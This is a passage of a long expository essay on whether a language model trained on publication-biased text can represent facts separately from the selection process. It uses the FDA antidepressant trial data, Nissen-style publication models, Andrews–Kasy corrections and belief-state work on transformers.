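# Whether a predictor of biased documents can hold unbiased beliefs about the world

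## What a text predictor reproduces and what it could believe

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large collection of documents to predict how a text continues. These documents are a biased sample of what people have found out. Researchers are more likely to write up a striking result than a null one, journals are more likely to print it, and reporters mention the unusual more often than the ordinary. A network has to reproduce this bias to predict such documents well, but it may still contain a more accurate estimate of the facts. Someone who has spent years running drug trials can guess quite accurately what the next journal article about a drug will report, and still think the drug is weaker than the article will make it look. The question is whether a text predictor can similarly represent the state of the world separately from the process that selects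 results for print, and how anyone could tell.

### What next-token training rewards

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, transforms those lists through many layers, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes pre-training, the main phase of training. Engineers feed in the opening of a passage, say from a Wikipedia article, then adjust the network's parameters slightly so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. They repeat this over much of the better text on the internet.

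The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. Write p for the true distribution of texts and q for the network's. The average penalty then splits into two parts:

average penalty = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the unpredictability of the texts, which no network can reduce. D(p‖q), the relative entropy, measures how far q departs from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best predictor is the one with q = p. *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (Resnik, 2024) defines the quality of a language model in the same way, as fidelity to the distribution of texts. Nobody can observe p directly, so a huge sample of documents is used in its place.

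The p in the formula is a distribution over documents. A drug's true effect influences the penalty only through what people wrote, so a trial that affected no document has no influence on the penalty.

### The antidepressant trials

*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2018) defines publication bias as a study's probability of being published depending on its result. This bias is difficult to measure because unpublished studies are hard to find. Antidepressants are a rare exception. In the United States, a drug company must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in support of an application for approval. It must fix the methods of analysis in advance and then submit the results, whether or not they are favorable. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant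 Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, took the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and searched for the matching journal articles.

| The FDA's reading | In print as positive | In print as not positive | Not in print | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| All trials | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

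Journal articles reported 48 of 51 trials as successes (94%), while the FDA counted 38 successes in 74 trials (51%). Of the 51 published trials, the FDA had judged 37 positive (73%). The fall from 94% to 73% therefore comes from 11 articles that presented an unsuccessful trial as a success, and the fall from 73% to 51% comes from unpublished trials. In those 11 articles, a favourable result replaced the outcome the investigators had chosen in advance, and nine of the articles omitted the original outcome entirely.

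The drugs also looked stronger in the journals. The effect size (the difference between drug and placebo in units of standard deviation) was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. The drugs did beat placebo on average, but by less than the journals suggested. Turner and colleagues could not determine whether authors had held back manuscripts, editors had rejected them, or both.

Selection also affects how published results are summarized. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* adds 31 trials of newer drugs to the original 74. Of the 15 negative trials published as negative, five had abstracts that still concluded the treatment was effective.

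Suppose a text predictor has to predict the verdict in one of these articles and has no other clue to it. If it gives "positive" a probability of 94%, its average penalty on the 51 articles is about 0.23 (in natural logarithms). If it gives 51%, the share of trials that the FDA judged positive, the penalty is about 0.68. Training would therefore push a network that gave 51% towards 94%, which is the right change for a network meant to predict text.

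### The fact, the selection process and the selected record

Ordinary talk about "biased data" doesn't distinguish three things in this case. The fact is the state of the world that a document is about, here how much this drug helps depressed patients, whether or not anyone reported it. The selection process determines which results people write up and publish, and in what form. The selected record is what that process leaves for a reader or a network. The FDA's files are also a record and not the fact, since a good drug can fail in a particular trial, but the companies could not drop failed trials from those files.

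Nissen and colleagues give each of the three its own place in a small mathematical model. (They reserve the word "fact" for whatever the research community accepts, which is closer to what is here called the corpus consensus: the answer that the documents, taken together, present as correct.) A claim is either true or false. An experiment on a false claim wrongly supports it with probability α, and an experiment on a true claim wrongly fails to support it with probability β. Positive results reach print with probability ρ₁ and negative ones with probability ρ₀. The chance that a published test is positive is then

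- for a true claim: (1 − β)ρ₁ / [(1 − β)ρ₁ + βρ₀]
- for a false claim: αρ₁ / [αρ₁ + (1 − α)ρ₀]

In one of their illustrations, α = 0.2, β = 0.4, every positive result is published along with one negative result in ten, and the claim being tested has a 10% chance of being true. A published test is then positive about 94% of the time if the claim is true and 71% of the time if it is false. Weighting these rates by the chance that the claim is true or false gives a 74% chance that the next published test will support the claim, even though the claim is probably false.

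"What would a paper on this report?" therefore has the answer "support for the claim, very likely". "What is the case?" has the answer "the claim is very likely false". Both answers are right, and someone who knew all the quantities would give both without any inconsistency. (Whether a reader who sees only the published results can work back to the truth is a harder matter, and depends on what else that reader knows about the selection.)

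The ideal predictor's output also depends on the kind of document it is continuing. It produces positive results at the journals' rate after an opening in the style of a journal abstract, and at close to the FDA's rate after one in the style of an FDA statistical review, even though the drug is equally good in both. Neither continuation alone shows what the network's estimate of the drug is, or whether it has one.

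### Dispositions to continue text

One reply to all this is that the network has no such estimate, and that only the question about documents ever reaches it. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, makes the case with the prompt "The first person to walk on the Moon was". A user who types this seems to ask about the Moon. What the user really asks, on Shanahan's account, is which words are most likely to follow that sequence in the public body of text, and "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that. "Little star" is a good answer to "Twinkle twinkle" in exactly the same sense. A bare model, he argues, has no knowledge in the proper sense, since predicting sequences is the whole of its basic operation. Knowing which word tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing what lies south of Rwanda. (The Moon example hides the difference well, since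 there the likely words and the truth coincide. With antidepressants they do not.)

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words get their meaning on a given occasion partly from the speaker's intentions, and that language models lack intentions of the right kind. On their view, a model's sentence about a drug does not strictly make a claim about the drug. They accept that people can still acquire true beliefs, and knowledge, from such outputs.

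Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the argument from sequence prediction infers how a trained network works from what training rewards, which does not settle the matter. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, not for truth, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. A network might likewise track facts about the world because doing so helps it predict what people will write about them.

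The network in the example could arrive at 74% in two ways. It could store the frequency with which papers of this sort report support, or it could combine an estimate of the probability that the claim is true (10%) with an estimate of how journals treat negative results. Both networks would give the same output on today's papers, but the second network's output depends on an internal estimate of the fact. If journals changed their habits, that network would need to update only its estimate of how they treat negative results. Separation means having distinct internal quantities for the fact and the selection process, so that one can change without the other.

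Journals do change how they report trials. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The share of negative trials that journals reported as negative had risen from 11% to 47%, and the inflation of the effect size had fallen from 0.10 to 0.05.

A network could take the second route, but that is no evidence that any network does. Resnik thinks it would be "shocking" if models that approximate human text so closely had not captured important parts of the hidden processes behind it, but he grants that a good approximation does not require the same processes. Some evidence comes from a related problem, stories in which a character believes something untrue. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that language models represent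 beliefs as distinct from reality, and that these representations can causally affect their answers to questions about such stories. So networks can distinguish what someone believes from what is true, at least when a short text lays out both, but representing a publication process that no document in the network's input describes is much harder.

Part of the dispute is about the word "belief". Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explains that he never meant to deny on metaphysical grounds that language models have beliefs. He finds the word misleading for a passive model that only outputs probabilities, because we originally used it for creatures that can go and check whether, for example, a pot is full. He finds it less misleading as systems gain ways to act and look things up. One can accept this and still ask whether the passive model contains an estimate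 of the fact.

### What would count as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a belief-like representation. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree, and each raises a further complication when the training text is a selective record of the world.

Accuracy means that the decoded representation should mostly be right about claims we would expect the model to get right. To test this, researchers need claims whose truth nobody disputes. The two philosophers note that on such claims, truth coincides with other properties, such as being "accepted by the scientific community". This is most of the difficulty here, because the answer key normally can't include claims on which truth and consensus differ. The FDA's files are valuable because they supply answers for claims of this kind.

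Coherence requires the representation to follow the rules of logic and probability. If a model gives "the drug works" a probability of 70%, it should give "the drug does not work" 30%, and rewording either claim should not change its probability. Testing for coherence catches crude failures. In earlier work, the same pair examined a probe (a small classifier that reads a property from a network's internal state) that seemed to detect truth. Its accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences. But a representation of what most Westerners believe can also be coherent, so it would pass much the same tests as a representation of what is true.

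Uniformity means that the same representation, decoded in the same way, should work across subjects. The cited evidence is somewhat unfavourable. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction in a network's activations that marks true statements can differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. When the record is selective, uniformity should also hold across kinds of document, so that the model's estimate of a drug's effect stays the same whether the drug appears in a press release or in a regulator's review.

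Use requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output, as one relies on a belief. Suppose a researcher alters the internal state that encodes "umbrellas keep people dry" so that it reads as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, the representation helped determine its recommendation. A quantity that correlates with the truth but has no effect on the output would not meet this requirement.

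Behaviour alone can supply part of the evidence. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of models 16 differently worded requests about each case, asking for probabilities, yes-or-no decisions, and bets at given odds. The cases came from screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments whose outcomes the models had to forecast. Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the responses, could predict the others. For highly capable models, it ranked the held-out responses correctly about 80% to 95% of the time; for weaker ones it did much worse. This is good evidence that a capable model's answers about a case are consistent with a single quantity, but it does not show what that quantity tracks. A model that estimated what the literature would conclude, and used that figure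 for every decision and bet, would be just as consistent. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

### What "unbiased" means here

A model's estimates are calibrated if its stated probabilities match the frequencies, so that, for example, 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability turn out true. "Unbiased" here means calibrated over all cases, published or not. A predictor that gave every antidepressant trial a 94% chance of a positive write-up would be calibrated on the 51 published articles, but 94% would be far too high as an estimate of the chance that a trial succeeded, measured across all 74 trials.

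Calibration is necessary but not sufficient. A model that answered 51% for each of the 74 trials would be calibrated but would not distinguish one trial from another, so accuracy remains a requirement.

Statisticians use "unbiased" differently. An estimator is unbiased if its average over repeated samples equals the true value, whatever that value is. A forecaster who adjusts a surprising trial result towards what similar drugs usually achieve is biased in this sense, and may be better calibrated as a result. Resnik starts from another definition, on which a system is more biased the more its output follows its prior leanings and the less it follows the case at hand.

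Freedom from social prejudice is another sense of "unbiased". Resnik gives the example that a nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. This is statistically true in the American setting he has in mind, but in many contexts it would still be wrong to guess from someone's clothes at a party that she is a nurse. A perfectly calibrated model could make that guess, and calibration does not settle whether it should, because that is a question about norms.

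### The predictor and the assistant

Most people use only assistants, which developers make by training text predictors further. In the most common method, the model produces several answers to the same prompt, people rate them, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those rated highly. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) sum up the two phases as learning to predict text and then learning to tell people what they want to hear.

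So an assistant's answer about a drug can differ from the predictor's for reasons that have nothing to do with the drug. If it adds that publication bias probably inflates the published effect, it may have a separate estimate of the effect, or the raters may have liked caveats. It may also be repeating Turner and colleagues, whose article has been in print since 2008: on antidepressants the correction is by now part of the record, and a model can give the right figure by quotation. In the other direction, an assistant that recites the journals' 0.41 may do so because raters preferred answers that agreed with the textbook, whatever lower figure the network may contain. (Getting such a figure out of a network is the problem that researchers call eliciting latent knowledge.)

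There is some evidence that further training can change a model's answers without removing the underlying bias. Resnik cites work by Hofmann and colleagues on models that developers had trained against racial bias. The models' output described African Americans favourably when explicitly discussing them, but was still prejudiced against speakers of African American English.

The same assistant can also give different answers to the same question. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times from the same starting point, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers on a given case depended on which stretch of reasoning came before. An estimate taken from an assistant mid-conversation therefore depends partly on the network and partly on the text it has just produced.

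## When a selected record is enough to recover the facts

A network can hold an accurate estimate of a drug's effect only if its training text contains enough information to form one. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when no two values of it would produce the same data. If two values would, even unlimited data of the same kind cannot distinguish them, whereas more data usually fixes the problem of a small sample. So before looking for the facts inside a network, it helps to ask what an ideal reader could learn from unlimited published papers. The answer depends mostly on what the reader knows about how those papers were selected.

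### When the reader knows the selection rule

Suppose a treatment has a true effect size of 0.2, and many teams test it, each with 50 people per group. Each team's estimate then has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2. An estimate is conventionally considered statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which for a positive estimate means above 0.392. Journals print every estimate above 0.392 and nothing else.

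About 17% of the studies get into print. The threshold lies 0.96 standard errors above the true effect, and the formula for the mean of a normal distribution cut off at that point gives

mean printed effect = 0.2 + 0.2 × φ(0.96) / [1 − Φ(0.96)] ≈ 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.49 ≈ 0.50

Here φ(0.96) is the height of the standard normal curve at 0.96, and 1 − Φ(0.96) is the area under the curve beyond that point. A perfect predictor of the abstracts must therefore predict an average reported effect of 0.50, while the correct belief about the treatment's effect is 0.2. A prediction of 0.2 would be too low for every abstract, since none reports an effect below 0.392.

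A reader who knows the rule can work out the true effect from the printed mean. A larger true effect always gives a larger printed mean, so each printed mean corresponds to exactly one true effect, and 0.50 corresponds to 0.2. But the printed mean changes little with the true effect, so each paper contributes little information. If the treatment did nothing, the few studies that reached print by chance would still average 0.47, and if its true effect were 0.4, the printed studies would average 0.55. Printed estimates vary around their mean with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the reader needs roughly 35 papers before the difference between 0.47 and 0.50 is twice the standard error of the average.

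*Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) gives a correction that works on a single paper. The correction finds the true effect for which the printed estimate would be the median of the estimates that journals would print. In the example above, a printed 0.475 corrects to 0.2. The correction matters most for results that have only just passed the threshold. If journals select only on significance, readers can take results at face value when they are very close to zero or more than about four standard errors from it.

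Knowing the selection rule matters just as much for yes-or-no claims. Suppose that ten tests of Nissen and colleagues' example claim, which starts with a 10% chance of being true, appear in print, eight positive and two negative. A test is three times as likely to come out positive if the claim is true as if it is false, and half as likely to come out negative. A reader who correctly applies Bayes' rule but thinks that journals print everything triples the odds for each positive result and halves them for each negative one, ending up 99.5% sure that the claim is true. A reader who applies Bayes' rule to the same ten papers, knowing that journals print only one in ten negative results, multiplies the odds by only 1.31 for each positive result and divides them by about 4.6 for each negative one, ending up at 4.5%.

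Nissen and colleagues think researchers usually cannot estimate accurately how strong publication bias is in a given field, so they assume that real readers resemble the first of these two.

### Two worlds with the same share of positive results

Suppose, then, that the reader doesn't know the rule. Studies have 80% power, meaning that they come out positive 80% of the time when the hypothesis is true, and a false-positive rate of 5%. Journals print every positive result. In world A, 10% of hypotheses are true and journals print 10% of negative results. In world B, half of all hypotheses are true and journals print about 52% of negative results. For every 10,000 tests:

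| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Positive results, all in print | 1,250 | 4,250 |
| Negative results | 8,750 | 5,750 |
| Negative results in print | 875 | 2,975 |
| Positive share of the printed record | 59% | 59% |
| Printed positives that are true | 64% | 94% |
| Replications of printed positives that would succeed | 53% | 76% |

A network that learned to predict the verdicts of these papers would correctly settle on 59% in both worlds, and more verdicts would never help it tell the worlds apart. Yet a positive finding is false more than a third of the time in world A and about one time in seventeen in world B.

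Replications, which repeat a study with new participants under the same protocol, can distinguish world A from world B. True findings replicate 80% of the time and false ones 5% of the time, so the success rate is 0.64 × 0.80 + 0.36 × 0.05 = 0.53 in world A and 0.941 × 0.80 + 0.059 × 0.05 = 0.76 in world B. This works only if the replicators report whatever they find. If journals selected replications by the same rule as original studies, the reader would have a second selected record instead of a check on the first.

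A count of all the tests would also be enough to tell the two worlds apart. If 1,000 papers are in print, researchers ran about 4,700 tests in world A and about 1,400 in world B, so a reader with a complete registry of studies could tell which world produced the papers. The printed record does not contain that count. If journals became half as likely to print every kind of result, 1,000 printed papers would look the same as before but would come from twice as many tests.

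Statisticians sometimes estimate how many studies stayed unpublished. *Empirical likelihood meta analysis with publication bias correction under Copas-like selection model* (2025) estimates the total number of studies, published and unpublished, together with the effect. It assumes a particular mathematical form for selection, in which a study is published when a hidden score exceeds zero, and the accuracy of the estimated number of missing studies depends on that assumption.

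### What identifies selection in real literatures

Andrews and Kasy found two ways to estimate a field's selection rule from data that are sometimes available. One uses replications, but not the number that succeed.

If someone replicates every printed study in the two worlds, including the negative ones, a reader can work out how strongly each world's journals favour positive results. The reader doesn't need to know the studies' power, their false-positive rate or how many hypotheses are true. Before journals select anything, a positive study followed by a negative replication must be exactly as common as the reverse, because both studies test the same hypothesis in the same way. In world A, each sequence occurs about 588 times in 10,000 tests. From these pairs, journals print all 588 positive originals but only about 59 negative ones, a ratio of ten to one. In world B, the printed counts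 are about 1,038 and 537, or roughly two to one. These are exactly the ratios at which journals in the two worlds favour positive results.

For results on a continuous scale, write f(x, y) for how often a printed estimate x goes with a replication estimate y, and p(x) for the chance that journals print an estimate x. Then

f(b, a) / f(a, b) = p(b) / p(a)

The method needs no assumption about the shape of p. It does assume that selection depends only on the original result, and that the original and the replication measure the same effect. To recover the distribution of true effects as well, Andrews and Kasy add the assumption that estimates are normally distributed around the true effects with known variances. The method recovers only relative publication probabilities, which are enough to correct estimates but not to determine the number of attempts.

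Their other method needs only studies of different sizes, not replications. In the example with a true effect of 0.2, published studies with 50 people per group average 0.50. With 200 per group, the standard error halves, the threshold for significance drops to 0.196, and the published average is 0.28. With 800 per group, nearly every study reaches significance and the average is 0.20. Without selection, all three averages would be the same. A reader who sees published effects shrink as studies grow can estimate how strong the selection is and what the effect would be without it.

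The assumption that true effects are unrelated to study size can easily fail. Researchers who expect a large effect may plan a small study, and small trials may enrol different patients from large ones. *Testing for Underpowered Literatures* (2024) calls the assumption far too strong for its setting. It works from the distribution of published t-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors) and instead assumes that publication bias always distorts this distribution in a way honest research never could.

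Where Andrews and Kasy could apply both methods, the results were close. For 18 laboratory experiments in economics, they estimated from the replications that insignificant results were 2.9% as likely to be published as significant ones. The estimate from the standard errors was 3.8%. For 73 psychology studies, the corresponding estimates for results that missed even the looser 10% level of significance were 0.9% and 1.7%. Of the 73 original confidence intervals, 62 excluded zero, but only 28 did after correction for selective publication.

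The agreement is encouraging, since the methods rest on different assumptions. But the economics figure probably overstates how selective journals are. The replicators picked the most important significant finding in each paper, so the estimate combines their selection with the journals'. Without replications, the results were more mixed. In the literature on minimum wages, the correction roughly halved the average estimated harm to employment. In 22 estimates of how mass deworming affects children's weight, Andrews and Kasy couldn't even determine the direction of selection.

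Correcting for selective publication can make an estimate worse if the correction's assumptions are wrong. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) tests a common model in which each band of results, such as all the insignificant ones, has its own chance of publication. The model detected the selection and recovered the true average in simulated literatures that met its assumptions. In a literature whose effects were not normally distributed, it detected selection in the wrong direction and moved the estimate from 0.13 to 0.17, further from the truth. Correction is harder when researchers also p-hack, running analyses until one comes out significant. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) can separate the effects of p-hacking from those of selective publication only by assuming that true effects are normally distributed and that the chance of publication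 changes in steps.

Outside information can replace some of these assumptions. *External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence* (2026) uses an external reference for how patients in trials' control groups fare. If control patients' outcomes influence publication only through the trial's reported effect, this reference is enough to recover how strongly journals favour some results over others. The overall share of trials that are published still has to come from another source.

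*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) proves that once a reader knows how results were selected for publication, the published numbers are enough to determine how often replications would succeed, without running any. The proof uses only the absolute size of each result, so it does not recover the direction of the effects.

All of these methods need numbers, which may or may not be in a text predictor's training data. Abstracts are a particularly selective source of them. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) reports a large gap around zero in the results that appear in abstracts, and notes that authors are less likely to put the confidence interval for a null finding in the abstract even when they publish it. A network trained mostly on abstracts would therefore learn from a more heavily selected record than one trained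 on full articles.

### Selection that leaves no trace

Methods that rely on published results alone work only if selection leaves some mark on those results. Faridani (2026) proves in *When is p-hacking detectable?* that selection can occur without leaving one.

Let H be a study's true effect in units of its standard error. The study reports T = H + Z, where Z is ordinary normal noise. An editor knows how true effects are distributed in the field but not the true effect in any particular study. For each submitted result t, the editor works out the probability that the true effect is at least some value c, and prints the paper with exactly that probability. How often a result t appears in print is then proportional to

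f(t) × P(H ≥ c | t) = P(H ≥ c) × f(t | H ≥ c)

where f(t) is how often studies produce the result t. The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule. The right-hand side describes a field in which every true effect is at least c and journals print everything. So the selective editor's journal contains exactly the same distribution of results as an honest journal in a field with much better treatments.

In Faridani's numerical example, true effects follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and c is 0. The printed results look exactly like honest reports on treatments that all help, but a third of them come from treatments whose true effect is below zero. The editor's probability, U, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the editor prints half of all submissions. The probability that a submission is printed and has a true effect below zero is U(1 − U), which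 averages one sixth, or a third of the half that are printed.

Comparing large and small studies doesn't reveal this editor's selection. If the editor takes each study's standard error into account when judging whether the treatment's effect is large enough, the published estimates and standard errors together still match those of an honest literature in which true effects are independent of study size. This does not contradict Andrews and Kasy, whose method assumes that publication depends only on the t-statistic.

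Researchers can also bias their results in ways that the distribution of those results doesn't reveal. Suppose that no treatment in a field works, and that researchers report standard errors half as large as the correct ones. They will declare 33% of their results significant instead of 5%, and their t-statistics will look exactly like those from a field with honest reporting and large, varied effects. Other practices are always visible in the distribution. For example, if researchers try a second analysis only when the first is insignificant, the distribution jumps at the significance threshold, which cannot happen with honest research.

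No real editor calculates probabilities like this, and the construction works only if the editor is right about the field as a whole and chooses at random in proportion to the probability. An editor who printed every paper above a fixed level of confidence would leave a visible jump. But editors surely do prefer results that they believe, and Faridani also shows that when true effects are spread over a range, a slightly different spread of effects can look almost the same as any small amount of selection. His test found distortions in 19,155 t-statistics from leading economics journals and none in 17,680 outcomes from large medical trials. The medical record may really be cleaner, since the reviewers who compiled it also searched for unpublished trials, but the test result alone cannot establish that.

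His proof leaves out replications, but they would reveal the editor's selection in the numerical example. In the honest field, original studies and replications would both average about 0.80 standard errors. In the selected field, the originals would average the same 0.80, but the replications would average only about 0.40.

Andrews and Kasy point out that even replications have a limit. An editor may have seen evidence about the true effect that never reaches readers, such as further experiments in the manuscript. Publication then depends on the true effect as well as on the printed result. Suppose that treatments with small effects were twice as common as readers think, and that journals were half as likely as readers think to print a study of one. The printed originals and their replications would look the same as if readers were right on both counts. Readers could still correct each printed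 study, but they couldn't tell how common small effects are among all the treatments that researchers have tried. Andrews and Kasy tested for this kind of selection in both sets of replications and found no sign of it, but with only 18 and 73 studies they could easily have missed it.

### The null result gap

It would be convenient to have one number for how far a body of text departs from the facts. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, proposes one in a paper about AI scientist systems, which generate hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results. The null result gap is

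Δ = P(the corpus presents the hypothesis as successful) − P(the hypothesis is true)

with both probabilities taken over published hypotheses. For psychology the rough figure is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The 0.36 is the success rate in a well-known attempt to replicate 100 psychology studies. The 0.92 is a supposition about how often the psychology literature presents a hypothesis as successful, though it is close to earlier counts that put the share of positive papers in psychology above 90%. Chauhan offers the result as an order of magnitude and not as a constant of the field.

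The second term, the share of published hypotheses that are true, is the harder one to determine. In world A, 39% of all published hypotheses, whether their results were positive or negative, are true, so the gap is 0.20. In world B, 63% are true, and the gap is −0.04. Both published records have the same share of positive results, so nobody could work out the gap from that share. That requires outside evidence about the facts, and the psychology figure uses replication success. Chauhan's definition treats replication and truth as the same, counting a hypothesis as true if it is true "or successfully replicating".

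They are not, as the treatment with a true effect of 0.2 shows. A team that wants to replicate it reads the journals, expects an effect of 0.50, and calculates that 63 people per group will give 80% power. Against the true effect, that study has a power of about 20%. Four replications in five will fail, although the treatment works. Every paper in this literature reports success and only a fifth of them replicate, so the gap comes out at 0.80, even though every paper is right that the treatment helps. (They are all wrong about how much.)

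*A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (Tanboga, 2026) describes the same chain of events in medicine. A small trial suggests that a drug cuts the rate of a bad outcome by 35%, and researchers plan a trial of 500 patients on that basis. But the true reduction is 8%, which the trial is far too small to detect, so everyone concludes that the first result failed to replicate. Tanboga advises readers to check whether the confidence interval rules out a worthwhile benefit. In an older survey he cites, only 6% of 71 "negative" trials had at least 90% power to detect a 25% improvement.

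The psychology figure can be roughly adjusted for this. If false claims replicate 5% of the time and true ones at a rate equal to the replications' power, then the share of true claims is (0.36 − 0.05) / (power − 0.05). With 80% power, 41% of the claims are true and the gap is 0.51. With 50% power, 69% are true and the gap is 0.23. So the gap could be less than half of what Chauhan's subtraction gives, and the replication rate alone is not enough to tell which figure is right.

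A low replication rate does not measure publication bias either. *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?* (2022) shows that the rate does not depend on how many insignificant results journals suppress. In World A, for example, replications of the printed positive results would succeed 53% of the time whether journals printed a tenth of the negative results or all of them. The paper also finds that low power can account for the whole shortfall in replications in experimental economics. This is consistent with the strong selection Andrews and Kasy found in the same field, because they compared the sizes of original and replication estimates rather than relying on the success rate.

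Chauhan also argues that an AI scientist would amplify the gap. The paper multiplies 1.4 for retrieving papers, 1.3 for summarising them and 1.2 for automated review to get a factor of 2.18. It calls these first-order estimates, loosely based on findings about other systems and settings. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured the multipliers in a working AI scientist, so the size of the effect is unknown. More cautious values of 1.1 each still give 1.33, but any three numbers above 1 would give amplification, so the multiplication adds no evidence that it happens. The 1.4 for retrieval also draws partly on a study of which results get published, and that selection is already part of the gap.

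### When the prior decides

Suppose again that there is a single claim, and that tests support 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Suppose also that 80% of the published tests are positive, however many appear. Journals must then be printing 37.5% of negative results if the claim is true, or 6.25% if it is false. Both explanations predict every future paper equally well. A reader who initially thought the claim 10% likely, and who finds the two publication rates equally plausible, will still think it 10% likely after ten thousand papers.

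A perfect text predictor is in the same position. It will correctly give an 80% probability that the next result is positive. Two such predictors that read only these papers would always make the same predictions, even if one gave the claim a 10% chance of being true and the other gave it 90%. Training penalises only predictions, so it would never correct either belief. Each predictor's belief about the claim comes from its prior, which is what it favoured before seeing the evidence. The best a calibrated model could do is remain uncertain.

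A large network is trained on far more than one set of papers. Its training text includes replication reports, trial registries, regulators' files like those on the antidepressants, and writing about publication bias itself. From any of these it might estimate how journals in some field behave, and it could apply that estimate to fields with no such evidence. (Whether training leads networks to do this is a separate question.) Applying the estimate elsewhere again assumes that the fields are similar, and journals in social psychology may not treat failed studies the way journals in psychiatry do.

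Sometimes the whole training corpus is consistent with two different states of the world. A network's belief about which one is real then depends on its prior, however well it predicts text. Researchers who inspected the network could perhaps find out what it believes and how firmly, but inspection can't supply evidence that the training text lacked. To get that evidence, someone has to replicate the studies or open the files of unpublished ones.

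## What in training could make a network keep facts and selection apart

Even when the training text contains enough evidence to recover the facts, a network will recover them only if doing so helps it predict text.

### One fact behind many documents

The main reason to expect that keeping facts and selection apart helps a network predict text is that one fact influences many documents. How well an antidepressant works affects the journal articles about it, its entries in trial registries, the regulator's review and any later replications, and each of these goes through a different selection process. A network that has learned from the regulator's review that the drug is weak can use that estimate to predict how a replication will turn out. A network with a good estimate of how journals select results can use it for every drug they cover. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, said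 in 2023 that predicting the next token well means that you "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) quotes this and calls the intuition natural but not formal.

A network could store fewer numbers by sharing one estimate of each drug's success rate across all kinds of document. Suppose the training text covers 1,000 drugs in four kinds of document. A network that stores a separate success rate for each drug in each kind of document needs 4,000 numbers, while one that stores a single estimate per drug and one measure of selection per kind of document needs 1,004.

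How much knowing which claims are true improves the network's predictions depends on the selection. In Nissen and colleagues' example, experiments support a true claim 60% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. Suppose half of all claims are true and the network must predict one verdict on each. The table shows how much knowing which claims are true would reduce its average penalty, in bits (the penalty for a guess between two equally likely outcomes is one bit).

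| Kind of document | Positive if the claim is true | Positive if it is false | Saved by knowing the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's files, with every result | 60% | 20% | 0.12 bits |
| Journals that print one negative result in ten | 94% | 71% | 0.07 bits |
| Journals that print no negative results | 100% | 100% | 0 |

So knowing the facts helps about half as much with predicting verdicts in the selective journals as in the regulator's files, and it doesn't help at all where journals print no negative results. The sizes of the printed effects still carry a little information, as in the earlier example with a significance threshold. Estimating the facts helps most in the least selective documents, but these are a small part of what people write about drugs, and the verdict is only a few of the thousands of words in each.

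### What optimal prediction requires

Training cannot reward a distinction that makes no difference to any text. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines exactly what a predictor has to retain from what it has read. A summary b of the text so far is a "belief state" if, for every quantity f that depends on the text still to come,

E[f(future text) | b] = E[f(future text) | everything read so far]

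Here E stands for the expected value. The summary may drop anything that makes no difference to future text. (The term is technical, and a belief state in this sense need not be a belief about drugs or about anything else outside the text.)

Shai, Marzen and their co-workers tested whether transformers, the type of network behind most language models, contain such summaries. They generated training text with hidden Markov models, which are simple machines that move between hidden states and emit a token at each move. One model they use as an illustration emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point and sees "01" can infer that the next digit is the random one. Someone who sees "10" can infer only that the next digit is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next digit has a 50% chance of being 0. If it is 0, the digit after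 "010" must be 0, while the digit after "100" must be 1. A reader who treated "01" and "10" alike, because they give the same prediction for the next digit, would be worse at predicting the digit after that.

The best possible reader holds a probability for each hidden state and updates it by Bayes' rule after every token. If η is the list of probabilities and T(x) is the table of chances that the machine emits x while moving from one state to another, the update is

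η′ = ηT(x) / (the sum of the entries of ηT(x))

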